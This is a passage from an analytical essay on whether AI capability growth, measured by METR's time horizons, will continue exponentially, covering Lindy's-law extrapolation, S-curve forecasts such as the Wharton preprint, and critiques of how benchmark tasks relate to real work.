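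### Choosing the start date

Alexander mentions GPT-1 as another possible starting point and dates it to 2017, but OpenAI released it in 2018. The table applies the formula to several start dates, with ages counted to mid-2026.

| Start of the trend | Age and median remaining life | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, exponential growth in training compute | 16 years | 11% |
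| 2017, Alexander's earlier date | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, Alexander's main date | 7 years | 22% |
| 2023, a later starting point that METR uses | 3 years | 40% |
| End of 2024, the change of pace that Epoch AI found | 1.5 years | 57% |

Alexander's version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. METR's measure began doubling faster around the end of 2024, so under this version the last row is more appropriate than the third. But the rule doesn't predict the direction of the next change, which might be another acceleration.

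The start date used in Lindy's law also has to match the growth rate. By late 2026, the doubling time of 3.6 months had lasted about two years, while the trend with a doubling time of seven months had lasted nearly eight. A horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, is 6.2 doublings above 27 hours. At the fast pace, it would arrive in 1.9 years, and Lindy's law gives that pace a 52% chance of lasting long enough. At the slow pace, it would take 3.6 years, and the longer trend has about a 68% chance of continuing that long. The data do not support combining the fast pace with the longer history to get both an early date and a high probability.

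### Objections to using Lindy's law

Lindy's law assumes complete ignorance, but people know some things about the limits of AI. Suppose a shortage of electricity or money meant the trend could last at most five more years. With Alexander's other assumptions unchanged, the chance of the trend ending within two years would rise from 22% to 53%. If the limit were twenty years away, the chance would be 30%.

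Defenders can reply that what we know may also rule out an early end to the trend. If data centres already under construction guaranteed one more year of growth, the chance of an end within two years would fall from 22% to 11%. According to Alexander, forecasters who study the causes in detail expect companies to keep scaling up AI at the current rate for another few years. He offers Lindy's law to readers who don't trust those forecasters. To reject the default, a sceptic has to say roughly when a particular limit will take effect, not just that there are limits.

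Another objection is that the derivation assumes people notice a trend at a random moment, but they notice trends when growth is spectacular. On an S-curve, absolute growth is fastest at the midpoint. If attention were proportional to the speed of growth, half of it would come after the quantity had passed half its ceiling. The typical observer would then see at most one more doubling, however long the trend had already lasted.

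METR's data can test this form of the objection. Under its assumptions, the chance that the ceiling is more than n times the current value is 1/n. When METR published its chart in March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour. Twenty months later it was 27 hours, which had a less than 4% chance of happening if those assumptions held. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the growth may have been smaller, but even tenfold growth had only a one in ten chance. People seem to have noticed this trend well before its midpoint.

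A related selection effect is harder to dismiss. Of the many measures of AI that researchers can track, the ones that rise fastest become famous. AI companies have targeted programming and mathematics, the fields in which Epoch AI found acceleration. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can score them. But in follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from different starting levels. Selection may therefore distort estimates of AI's abilities more than estimates of how fast they are improving.

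Alexander's list of premature forecasts is also selective, because he chose cases in which growth outlasted the predictions. He mentions the airspeed record only as an example of a trend that did stop. Estimating how often trends outlast such predictions would require a sample chosen without regard to outcome.

### A trend that depends on rising spending

The strongest objection to extrapolating the trend is that we can see some of what drives AI progress, because companies pay for it and much of their spending is visible. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* applies this reasoning to the recent acceleration, which it attributes to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. While reinforcement learning used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could expand it very quickly. Going from 1% to 50% of the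 total, for instance, is a fiftyfold increase that needs no extra computers. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total computing power. The post therefore expects progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

By November 2026 the predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures, although the period it was predicted for has a year left. The post's median estimate, based on what the current rate suggests, is still that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, is about three years away.

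Growth may also accelerate if AI speeds up the work of improving AI, which would make progress less dependent on ever-larger budgets. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's study of Anthropic concluded that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the company's recent acceleration, and found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders have reason to be cautious about these findings, because Anthropic removed evidence from the published report, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

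Alexander asks anyone who departs from the default to name a cause and say when or how it should change the trend, and both accounts meet that standard.

### Trusting the curve more than the explanation

Some defenders of extrapolation would give limited weight to explanations of what drives a trend. They argue that a forecaster who lists the drivers will nearly always leave some out. The limits of existing methods are easy to see, but the methods that will replace them do not exist yet, so detailed explanations tend to exaggerate obstacles. Alexander notes, for example, that AI developers have repeatedly found ways around predicted shortages of training data.

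On this view, a trend may persist because of something broader than any one method, such as a strong incentive that keeps drawing in money and talented people. When one approach stops yielding gains, that money and talent go toward finding another. This would explain how people who simply extended the curve could be right even when their reasons were wrong.

It is hard to know when to trust the curve. A forecaster in 2009 who extended Spain's past economic growth over the next ten years would have done badly. In Armstrong and Collopy's tests, extending a trend did worse than forecasting no change when known causes pushed against the trend, which is evidence against ignoring causes. A replacement method also may not arrive in time to keep a curve smooth, and progress could pause for years between methods, as it has in other technologies.

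Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) names the two attitudes in its title, and Naam urges forecasters to become "AI empiricists" now that companies publish data on real work. Schrittwieser is an extrapolator, since his essay concludes that extending straight lines on graphs probably gives a better picture of the future than most experts do. His results so far support that for a year or two ahead, but over a decade the same method relies on drivers that nobody has yet identified.

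## The case for expecting the curve to flatten

People who expect AI progress to slow often start from the history of individual technologies. A new method improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then reaches limits that further refinement can't remove, so its progress follows an S-curve. On this view, a long exponential trend is a series of S-curves, with each method starting to improve as the previous one levels off. Growth continues only while people keep finding new methods, and they can't schedule those discoveries.

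Even defenders of extrapolation accept the airspeed record as an example of a curve that flattened. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that three or four generations of technology, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets, each improved until it reached its limit. Ramjets reached theirs at about 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands because nobody had enough reason to develop a successor.

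If growth comes from a series of AI methods, its pace depends on how often new ones arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that each method multiplies the time horizon by 16 before it runs out, and a new one arrives every 28 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so the horizon doubles every seven months on average, the long-run pace METR first reported. If methods arrived every 56 months instead, the average doubling time would be 14 months. If they stopped arriving, growth would end when the current method ran out. Anyone who extends the exponential line is therefore also predicting that new methods will arrive often enough, and add enough, to sustain it.

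The view that progress will slow still has support in late 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, a November report from Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI concludes that scaling is hitting limits. But the most detailed attempt to find a bend in METR's data came nine months earlier.

### The Wharton forecast

In a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. The three work at the University of Pennsylvania, two of them at its Wharton business school. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

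h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is a model's 50% time horizon, d is its release date, and γ is the ceiling. In the best fit, the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

An inflection point in early June 2025 implies a rough ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A curve that passes between them is at about 1 hour 40 minutes in early June. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling would be about 3 hours 20 minutes.

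### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues know that a curve fitted to past data cannot settle the matter, so they also offer an explanation for a plateau. Until about 2023, they argue, AI improved because developers used more data and larger models, and then the cost of scaling slowed that down. Training models to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, kept overall progress going. They treat a model's horizon as the product of the two abilities:

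h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Ge and colleagues model base ability b and reasoning ability r each as an S-curve over release date, with r set to zero for models that don't reason. When they fitted this to METR's data, the inflection point fell on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

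There is good evidence that reasoning was a separate source of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen data after the first stage of training, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The evidence is weaker for the claim that base ability has stalled. According to Lorica, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic have published internal measurements of pretraining loss across successive generations of models, and improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

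Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of their model, in which ability is the product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α ≥ 2

Well before its inflection point, each of these S-curves grows at a rate of about 1 per unit of time. Well after it, the curve is almost constant. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so the growth rate of the product is roughly the number of components that still have room to grow. This gives three phases:

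- Up to time 0, all k components are growing, and f stays within a factor of five of an exponential curve proportional to e^(kx).
- Between the first and last inflection points, the growth rate falls by about one each time a component saturates.
- After the last inflection point, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

With three components and an initial doubling time of four months, the doubling time would lengthen to six months, then to twelve, and then growth would stop.

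In the theorem the doubling time can only get longer, whereas the doubling time METR measured got shorter around the end of 2024. The difference arises because every component in the simplified product grows exponentially from the start, including those nobody has invented yet. The two-part model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data avoids this, because its reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. The theorem shows that a plateau can follow a long stretch of nearly exponential growth. Whether AI is on such a path depends on how many components are still to come.

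### Why the fit was fragile

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and METR's estimated horizons.

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | the horizons | 27 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | passes and fails on the tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | the logarithms of the horizons | 340 |
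| Two-part model with splines, which are flexible curves | passes and fails on the tasks | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | passes and fails on the tasks | 2,875 |

None of the 15 models had a horizon much above three hours, so these errors only make sense if they are in squared minutes. Their square roots give a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the single S-curve and 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

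The scoring favours the S-curve, so this result is not as clear a win as it looks. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimising squared error in minutes, which is also the measure used in the table. METR fitted its line by minimising squared error in logarithms. This difference matters a lot. A spline can bend to follow almost any pattern, yet it scored worse than METR's simple exponential because its parameters came from a different fitting procedure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

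Squared error in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that tabulates METR's original figures, lists 2.4 seconds for GPT-2. A curve that put GPT-2 at 24 seconds would be wrong by a factor of ten but would miss by only 0.36 minutes. A curve that was 10% out on GPT-5, which has a horizon of 137 minutes, would miss by about 14 minutes. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts about 1,400 times as much as the GPT-2 error. If the errors are squared on a logarithmic scale instead, the GPT-2 error counts nearly 600 times as much as the GPT-5 error. Logarithms are the natural choice for testing exponential growth because they give equal ratios equal weight.

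The single S-curve therefore mostly describes the models released from late 2024 onwards. Ge and colleagues observe that these lie on its nearly straight middle section, but any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon rose from 92 to 137 minutes in 113 days, a doubling time of about six and a half months. That is almost exactly METR's long-run exponential pace, so the same points also fit the exponential.

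Ge and colleagues also had only 15 data points and used all of them for fitting, which left none to test the forecast. Their two-part model has six parameters for its trend, and at most seven of the 15 AI models can reason, so its estimate of when reasoning will saturate rests on very little data. Another reason for caution is that their two approaches put the main bend a year apart, in June 2025 and June 2026.

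### What the next models did to the forecast

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date. The model's horizon of about 12 hours was more than three times the implied ceiling. Alexander ranks the Wharton forecast first in a list of S-curves that people predicted too early.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the ceiling before the preprint appeared. METR added it on 19 December 2025, with an estimate of nearly five hours on the original 170 tasks. The list of models Ge and colleagues used ends one month earlier. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR later noted that the upper end of its confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate, so including the model might not have changed anyone's mind.

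Part of the jump to 12 hours came from METR's change of tasks in January. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new tasks, but dividing 12 hours by 1.55 to adjust for this still gives more than twice the ceiling. The low end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, would only just exceed the ceiling after the same adjustment. Later models clearly exceeded it, with horizons of up to 27 hours in the November update from Kinniment and colleagues.

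The two-part model did better, but its forecast also appears to have been too low. METR's seven-month trend, continued from GPT-5, gives a horizon of just under seven hours for early July 2026, when the two forecasts diverge. Reasoning ability would then be about halfway to its ceiling and could still roughly double the horizon, to 13 or 14 hours, and base ability could perhaps add a little more. The November figure is about twice that, although it comes from harder tasks.

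The seven-month exponential was also too low. Extended from GPT-5 to November 2026, it gives about 10.6 hours. The reported 27 hours is 2.5 times that figure and eight times the single S-curve's forecast.

Ge and colleagues did not present their dates as reliable predictions. They say they want "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they call for checking which forecasts do best as new data arrive. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a much more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In its abstract, they still say they are not offering a rigorous forecast, and they also call for better ways to evaluate forecasts of AI.

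The date proved wrong, but that does not refute the argument about components. If reasoning training produced much of the progress since late 2024, extending the line assumes either that such training can still deliver much more or that something comparable will follow. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether another breakthrough of that size is likely, and they leave the question to others. *METR Time Horizons* offers a more testable version of the same argument, forecasting a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning can no longer expand so quickly.

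### Why noisy early data cannot fix a ceiling

METR and the Wharton team fitted the same kind of curve to largely the same models, but one put the inflection point in the past and the other put it in the future. Such disagreement is normal for S-curves. METR warns that when the data cover only the rising left side, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

The blog post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* attributes the difficulty to the term that slows growth, which barely affects early data. Sandberg and colleagues cite work on a growth model in which early observations help estimate the growth rate but are nearly useless for estimating the ceiling, while the reverse is true after the inflection point.

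Sandberg and colleagues generated five points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, all from before the inflection point, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then estimated the ceiling and repeated the exercise 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate, but they warn that any single estimate is far less certain. They had also ruled out ceilings above 2 in advance. Nobody can set such a limit for AI, where people disagree about whether the ceiling is twice the present level or a million times higher.

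Even many data points may not show where an S-curve will flatten. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated noisy data from a known S-curve and refitted the curve as each point arrived. With more than 40 points, well into the straight middle section, the fitted curve was still wrong. It matched the true curve only once the data began to level off. The Wharton team had 15 points and believed these came from the middle section.

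In an epidemic that Sandberg and colleagues simulated, early fits also tended to put the inflection point near the present. The estimate kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the true inflection point arrived. Even knowing the inflection point may not be enough to predict the ceiling. They construct curves that are identical up to that point and then approach different ceilings, which is possible because only a symmetrical S-curve has to bend at half its final height.

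Measurement error makes it even harder to tell a logistic curve from an exponential in METR's data. A logistic curve falls below the matching exponential by a factor of two only when it reaches half its ceiling, and the estimate of a single model's time horizon is often uncertain by about that much. Combining many models reduces the error, but only a few models set a new record each year.

The same mathematics limits what optimists can conclude from not yet seeing a bend in the curve. Even if the data proved that AI had not reached the midpoint of a logistic curve, the ceiling would be certain only to be at least twice the current level. That guarantees one more doubling, or less than four months of growth at 3.6 months per doubling.

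### Whether AI needs a new paradigm

Many people who expect a plateau base their view on a claim about methods rather than on fitted curves. They hold that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, can never become artificial general intelligence, and that reaching it will take a fundamentally new approach. Two well-known critics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, think the field went wrong with LLMs and the transformer, the network design LLMs use. LeCun expects the successor to be another form of deep learning, while Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else.

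In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence needs a new paradigm, but disputes that this puts it far in the future. He lists the main steps towards current models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He then applies Lindy's law to the wait for the next step. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something equally important is nine more years. The same rule gives a 25% chance that the wait is at most a third of the transformer's age, or three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of about five years or less.

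This is a good reply to anyone who treats the need for a new paradigm as proof that general intelligence is decades away, but a much weaker reply to anyone who expects a plateau. If LLMs stopped improving and only an advance as large as the transformer could restart progress, Alexander's figures would imply an even chance of waiting more than nine years, which is long enough for 30 doublings at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

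Alexander gives two reasons to expect a shorter delay. First, AI companies have had little need for alternatives while LLMs keep improving. If progress stalled, they would try the proposals they already have, and he expects only a few months of confusion. Second, a new method could start at full scale. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, but companies now own the large computers. That makes the second reason stronger than the first, which assumes that one of the existing proposals will work. The critics doubt this.

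The expected wait depends heavily on how large the missing piece is. Step-by-step reasoning was a smaller change than the transformer, but it was enough to speed up METR's trend. Counting from 2024, Lindy's law gives a median wait of about two years for another change of that size. The estimate also depends on which advances are listed, because the list has three entries since 2017 and none between 1967 and 2010. Discoveries may be arriving faster, or recent ones may look more important now than they will in fifty years.

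Alexander expects the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI itself, to make up for discoveries becoming harder. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, perhaps as early as 2027, though OpenAI benefits when people believe this. But more researchers may not mean more variety. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) describes an October preprint on computer-science research from 1990 to 2025, which suggests that a major AI breakthrough draws so much attention to the winning approach that fewer kinds of ideas remain available for the next one. Popular AI cautions that this is a hypothesis about how research works, not evidence that transformers have reached a technical limit.

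### AI winters

AI has had long pauses before. In the "AI winters", usually dated to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, funding and interest collapsed after the field failed to deliver what researchers had promised. If progress comes in a stack of S-curves, these periods look like the flat stretches between one method and the next.

Chess has one of the longest records of AI capability, and the best programs kept getting stronger through both winters. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, during the second. But chess is a narrow test, and few other abilities have a comparable record from those years, so progress on language or vision could have stalled without showing up in any chart.

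Chess programs also improved partly because computers got faster, which other industries paid for regardless of AI budgets. Today's leading models rely on data centres that companies build specifically for AI, so a new collapse in funding would affect the trend much more directly.

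## The case that the trend line does not show what AI can do in practice

A forecast of the trend line's value in 2028 is useful only to someone who knows what AI can do at that value. Some critics of extrapolation argue that nobody has established which abilities correspond to which values. Others argue that the tasks used to measure the trend differ too much from real work. Both objections would apply even if the trend continued exactly as METR's data suggest.

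### The missing threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that advanced AI could kill everyone, but they decline to use trend lines to predict when. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, they accept that a line which has been steady for many years will often continue for another year or two. But they argue that people want to know what will happen as the line rises, and they can't work that out from the line itself.

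Their example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity falls smoothly as models grow, so forecasters can extend the trend, but nobody could have worked out in advance what perplexity a model needs to play chess at a given level. Researchers have to build the model and watch it play. The same is true of the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

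A time horizon has a more familiar unit than perplexity, but forecasters still have to decide how long a horizon AI needs before it can, say, replace a programmer. According to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), METR and others favour a threshold of one month, while the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolates the 80% horizon to between 3 and 125 years.

Because the trend is exponential, that disagreement matters less than it seems to. Going from 3 years to 125 takes 5.4 doublings, or about 19 months at METR's recent pace and just over three years at the older pace of one every seven months. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about the threshold by a factor of 40 and still get the date roughly right. It would be a bigger problem if the tasks used to measure the trend never required the ability in question, because then no point on the line would correspond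 to it.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, a newsletter for Epoch AI, gives the example of a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. The table didn't mention the abilities that seemed most important by 2025: answering questions, understanding written passages, generating images, programming and mathematics. Someone who extended every trend in it would have predicted better versions of 2016's systems and missed all of these abilities.

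Erdil thinks economists keep making this mistake. An influential 2013 paper on jobs and computers assumed that a programmer would have to write down rules for every situation, a requirement that deep learning then removed. Later writers described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, shortly before models began producing text and pictures. Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The estimate assumes that language models can affect about 20% of tasks, that automation is worth paying for in 23% of those (4.6% of all tasks), and that it cuts costs on them by about 15%. Erdil finds this reasonable for a somewhat better chatbot, but not for the AI that will exist in ten years.

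Not knowing where on the trend line an important ability will appear is no reason to expect slow change. The ability might appear at a level the line will reach next spring, or it might need something the line doesn't track and take decades. Erdil expects extrapolation to understate change, because most of the economic gains should come from tasks that AI can't yet do, but thinks it is often the more reliable method for tasks that models already do at some minimal level.

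For the rest, Erdil would start from the human brain, which proves that a task is possible and suggests what resources it should require. By Erdil's estimates, AI developers already have as much computing power as a brain and, for most tasks, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that the computation needed to find one lies somewhere between the amount already used, perhaps 10^30 operations, and 10^45, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. If each power of ten is equally likely and the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover three of the fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the reasoning. The method still relies on extrapolation, since the thousandfold growth is a projected trend. The evidence also doesn't establish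 that each power of ten is equally likely.

### Scores that rank models but don't measure distances

Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be silly to call them 50% better. Lewis argues that measures of AI have the same weakness. They usually put models in the right order, but they don't show how far apart they are. On a temperature scale, by contrast, a rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase wherever it starts. Lewis thinks that without a scale like that, claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall have no definite meaning.

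The Epoch Capabilities Index may look like such a scale. It assumes that a model of capability C, on a benchmark of difficulty D, scores

σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% puts it level, and 88% puts it two units above. The step from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice the step from 27% to 50%, but only because Epoch AI chose the logistic function. Lewis points out that other functions can fit the scores just as well and would give different distances.

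Lewis considers that a fairly minor problem. A larger one is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Many of those published since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. This could make steady progress look faster from 2024 onwards. METR's chart may bend for a similar reason as models move from its shortest tasks, which are single actions, to its longer ones, which have many steps.

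If Lewis is right, the two measures may share a distortion, so they don't independently confirm that progress sped up in 2024. WeirdML, a single benchmark whose content didn't change in this way, showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's study. That fits this explanation, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

Time horizons have a true zero, so two hours is twice one hour, but an AI with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. If ability were proportional to the horizon, Claude Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes, would be more than twice as capable as Claude Opus 4.5, at 293. That one update would have added more ability than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests instead that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, as research on human test-taking indicates. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential growth in the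 horizon, because people take exponentially longer on harder tasks.

Redrawing the axis does not change the date when a model is predicted to pass a particular test, provided the forecaster extends the same curve, because the trend and the threshold move together. Lewis's objection does more to weaken statements about size and speed, such as the claim that AI improved twice as much this year as last.

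### Clean tests and messy work

In a March 2025 paper, METR acknowledged five differences between its tasks and ordinary work. A program scores the results, which rules out many open-ended tasks. The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom causes it to fail the task. The environment changes only when the model changes it.

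METR turned these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task that takes people a minute or longer. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this should have been METR's main result, because METR itself says the messier tasks are closer to real ones.

The result shows that the headline horizon overstates what the models of early 2025 could do in a typical job. It is weaker evidence against the trend, because the best model then had a horizon of about an hour and METR found that success rates were rising at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. If that has continued, messiness delays a given level of performance but doesn't prevent it.

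Witkin also criticizes the human completion times used in the chart. METR recruited 140 people, mostly through its staff's professional contacts. The original chart used 286 successful attempts at 97 of the longer tasks, or about three per task. METR paid participants $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed, so most people would have earned more by working slowly. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on short tasks, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

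On a set of real problems in METR's own code, the engineers who maintain that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders METR had hired. A task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might therefore take an insider between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. The insider's time is the relevant one for an employer deciding whether to replace an experienced engineer. At 3.6 months per doubling, the difference equals 8 to 15 months of progress.

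Witkin argues that the errors can change the slope of the trend line as well as its height. Experts may save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make true progress slower than METR reports. This is plausible, but METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend the other way. Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals ignore uncertainty in the human completion times, and expects that uncertainty to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals widened by only 14%, but that calculation covers random variation between attempts, not any bias that affects everyone METR hired.

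Witkin also estimates that almost two thirds of the longer tasks carry some risk that models saw them or their solutions in training. In 2026, METR published a check showing that leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by less than 10% for most recent models, which suggests the problem matters less than Witkin fears.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but reject the graph's vertical axis altogether. They argue that how long a task takes depends on too many things to measure its difficulty. Counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is longer. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years, so it's unclear where songwriting belongs on the chart. Marcus and Davis think one reasonable set of tasks could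 give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds and another could give it 20 minutes.

Marcus and Davis are right that a horizon describes a particular set of tasks, not tasks in general. But the horizon has predicted later results on similar software tasks well, which suggests that it measures something real. They also expected that progress outside software might look quite different. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though from different starting levels, so this objection has held up better for the level of ability than for its rate of growth.

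In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR added Claude Mythos to its chart in May 2026, Marcus focuses on reliability. Succeeding half the time is a low bar, and METR publishes no time horizons for 95% or 99% success. On its fitted curve, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours at 50% success to about 70 minutes at 80%, 5 minutes at 95% and 20 seconds at 99%. The last two figures are very rough because the curve fits short tasks badly.

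How much the failure rate matters depends on how easily the result can be checked. A programmer who can test it in a minute may accept a model that fails half the time, but a company that sends the result straight to customers can't. Trying again doesn't always help, since GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks closest to its time horizon.

Productivity has followed the horizon only loosely. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of working programmers first found that AI slowed them down by about 20% and later found, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about 20%.

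### Work that needs judgment

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. Much of programming and mathematics allows this, but finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take a year, and people may still disagree about the answer. If this kind of training produced much of the recent progress, the trend on checkable tasks could continue for years while judgment improved far more slowly.

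METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind because they would matter for automating AI research. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. They did much worse on the judgment tasks, and none of their evaluation designs was useful to METR's staff. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised by the weakness on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative tests and called for much more such work.

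A score of zero is hard to extrapolate from. Models whose proposals were nearly useful and models whose proposals were hopeless would both get zero, so the result doesn't indicate whether success is one model generation away or ten. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which is some evidence that progress hasn't stopped completely.

### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

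The largest published gap between the trend and real work comes from Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who predicted the rise of cheap solar power early. He argued against a runaway acceleration of AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In November 2026, he compared the horizons that METR's measure would imply for recent models, the horizons in the scenario *AI 2027*, and figures from inside OpenAI and Google.

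Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch index. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, the ratios were 111 and 114. A separate estimate for the strongest models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

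OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses a different kind of measurement, based on real sessions between researchers and coding agents, which are AI models that carry out programming work over many steps. An AI classifier judged whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. In the same report, OpenAI announces that it has an "automated research intern" able to do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

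In November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), it counts how often agents finished without human intervention. The first two rows of the table show those rates. The other two are rough estimates, calculated by applying METR's logistic curve to those rates and treating every task as if it were in the middle of its band.

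| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. But both are far shorter than two hours, so the 80% figure in this calculation depends on extending a curve well beyond the data.

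The first objection that Naam's essay answers is that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure, and the 26.7-hour estimate gives some reason to agree. That estimate appears to be a horizon at 80% success, but the longest horizon METR reported in November was 27 hours at 50% success. If the slope for those models resembles that of Claude Opus 4.6, their 80% horizon would be about 2.7 hours, which is about 13 times OpenAI's figure rather than 133 times. Much of the largest gap may therefore come from converting one measure into another.

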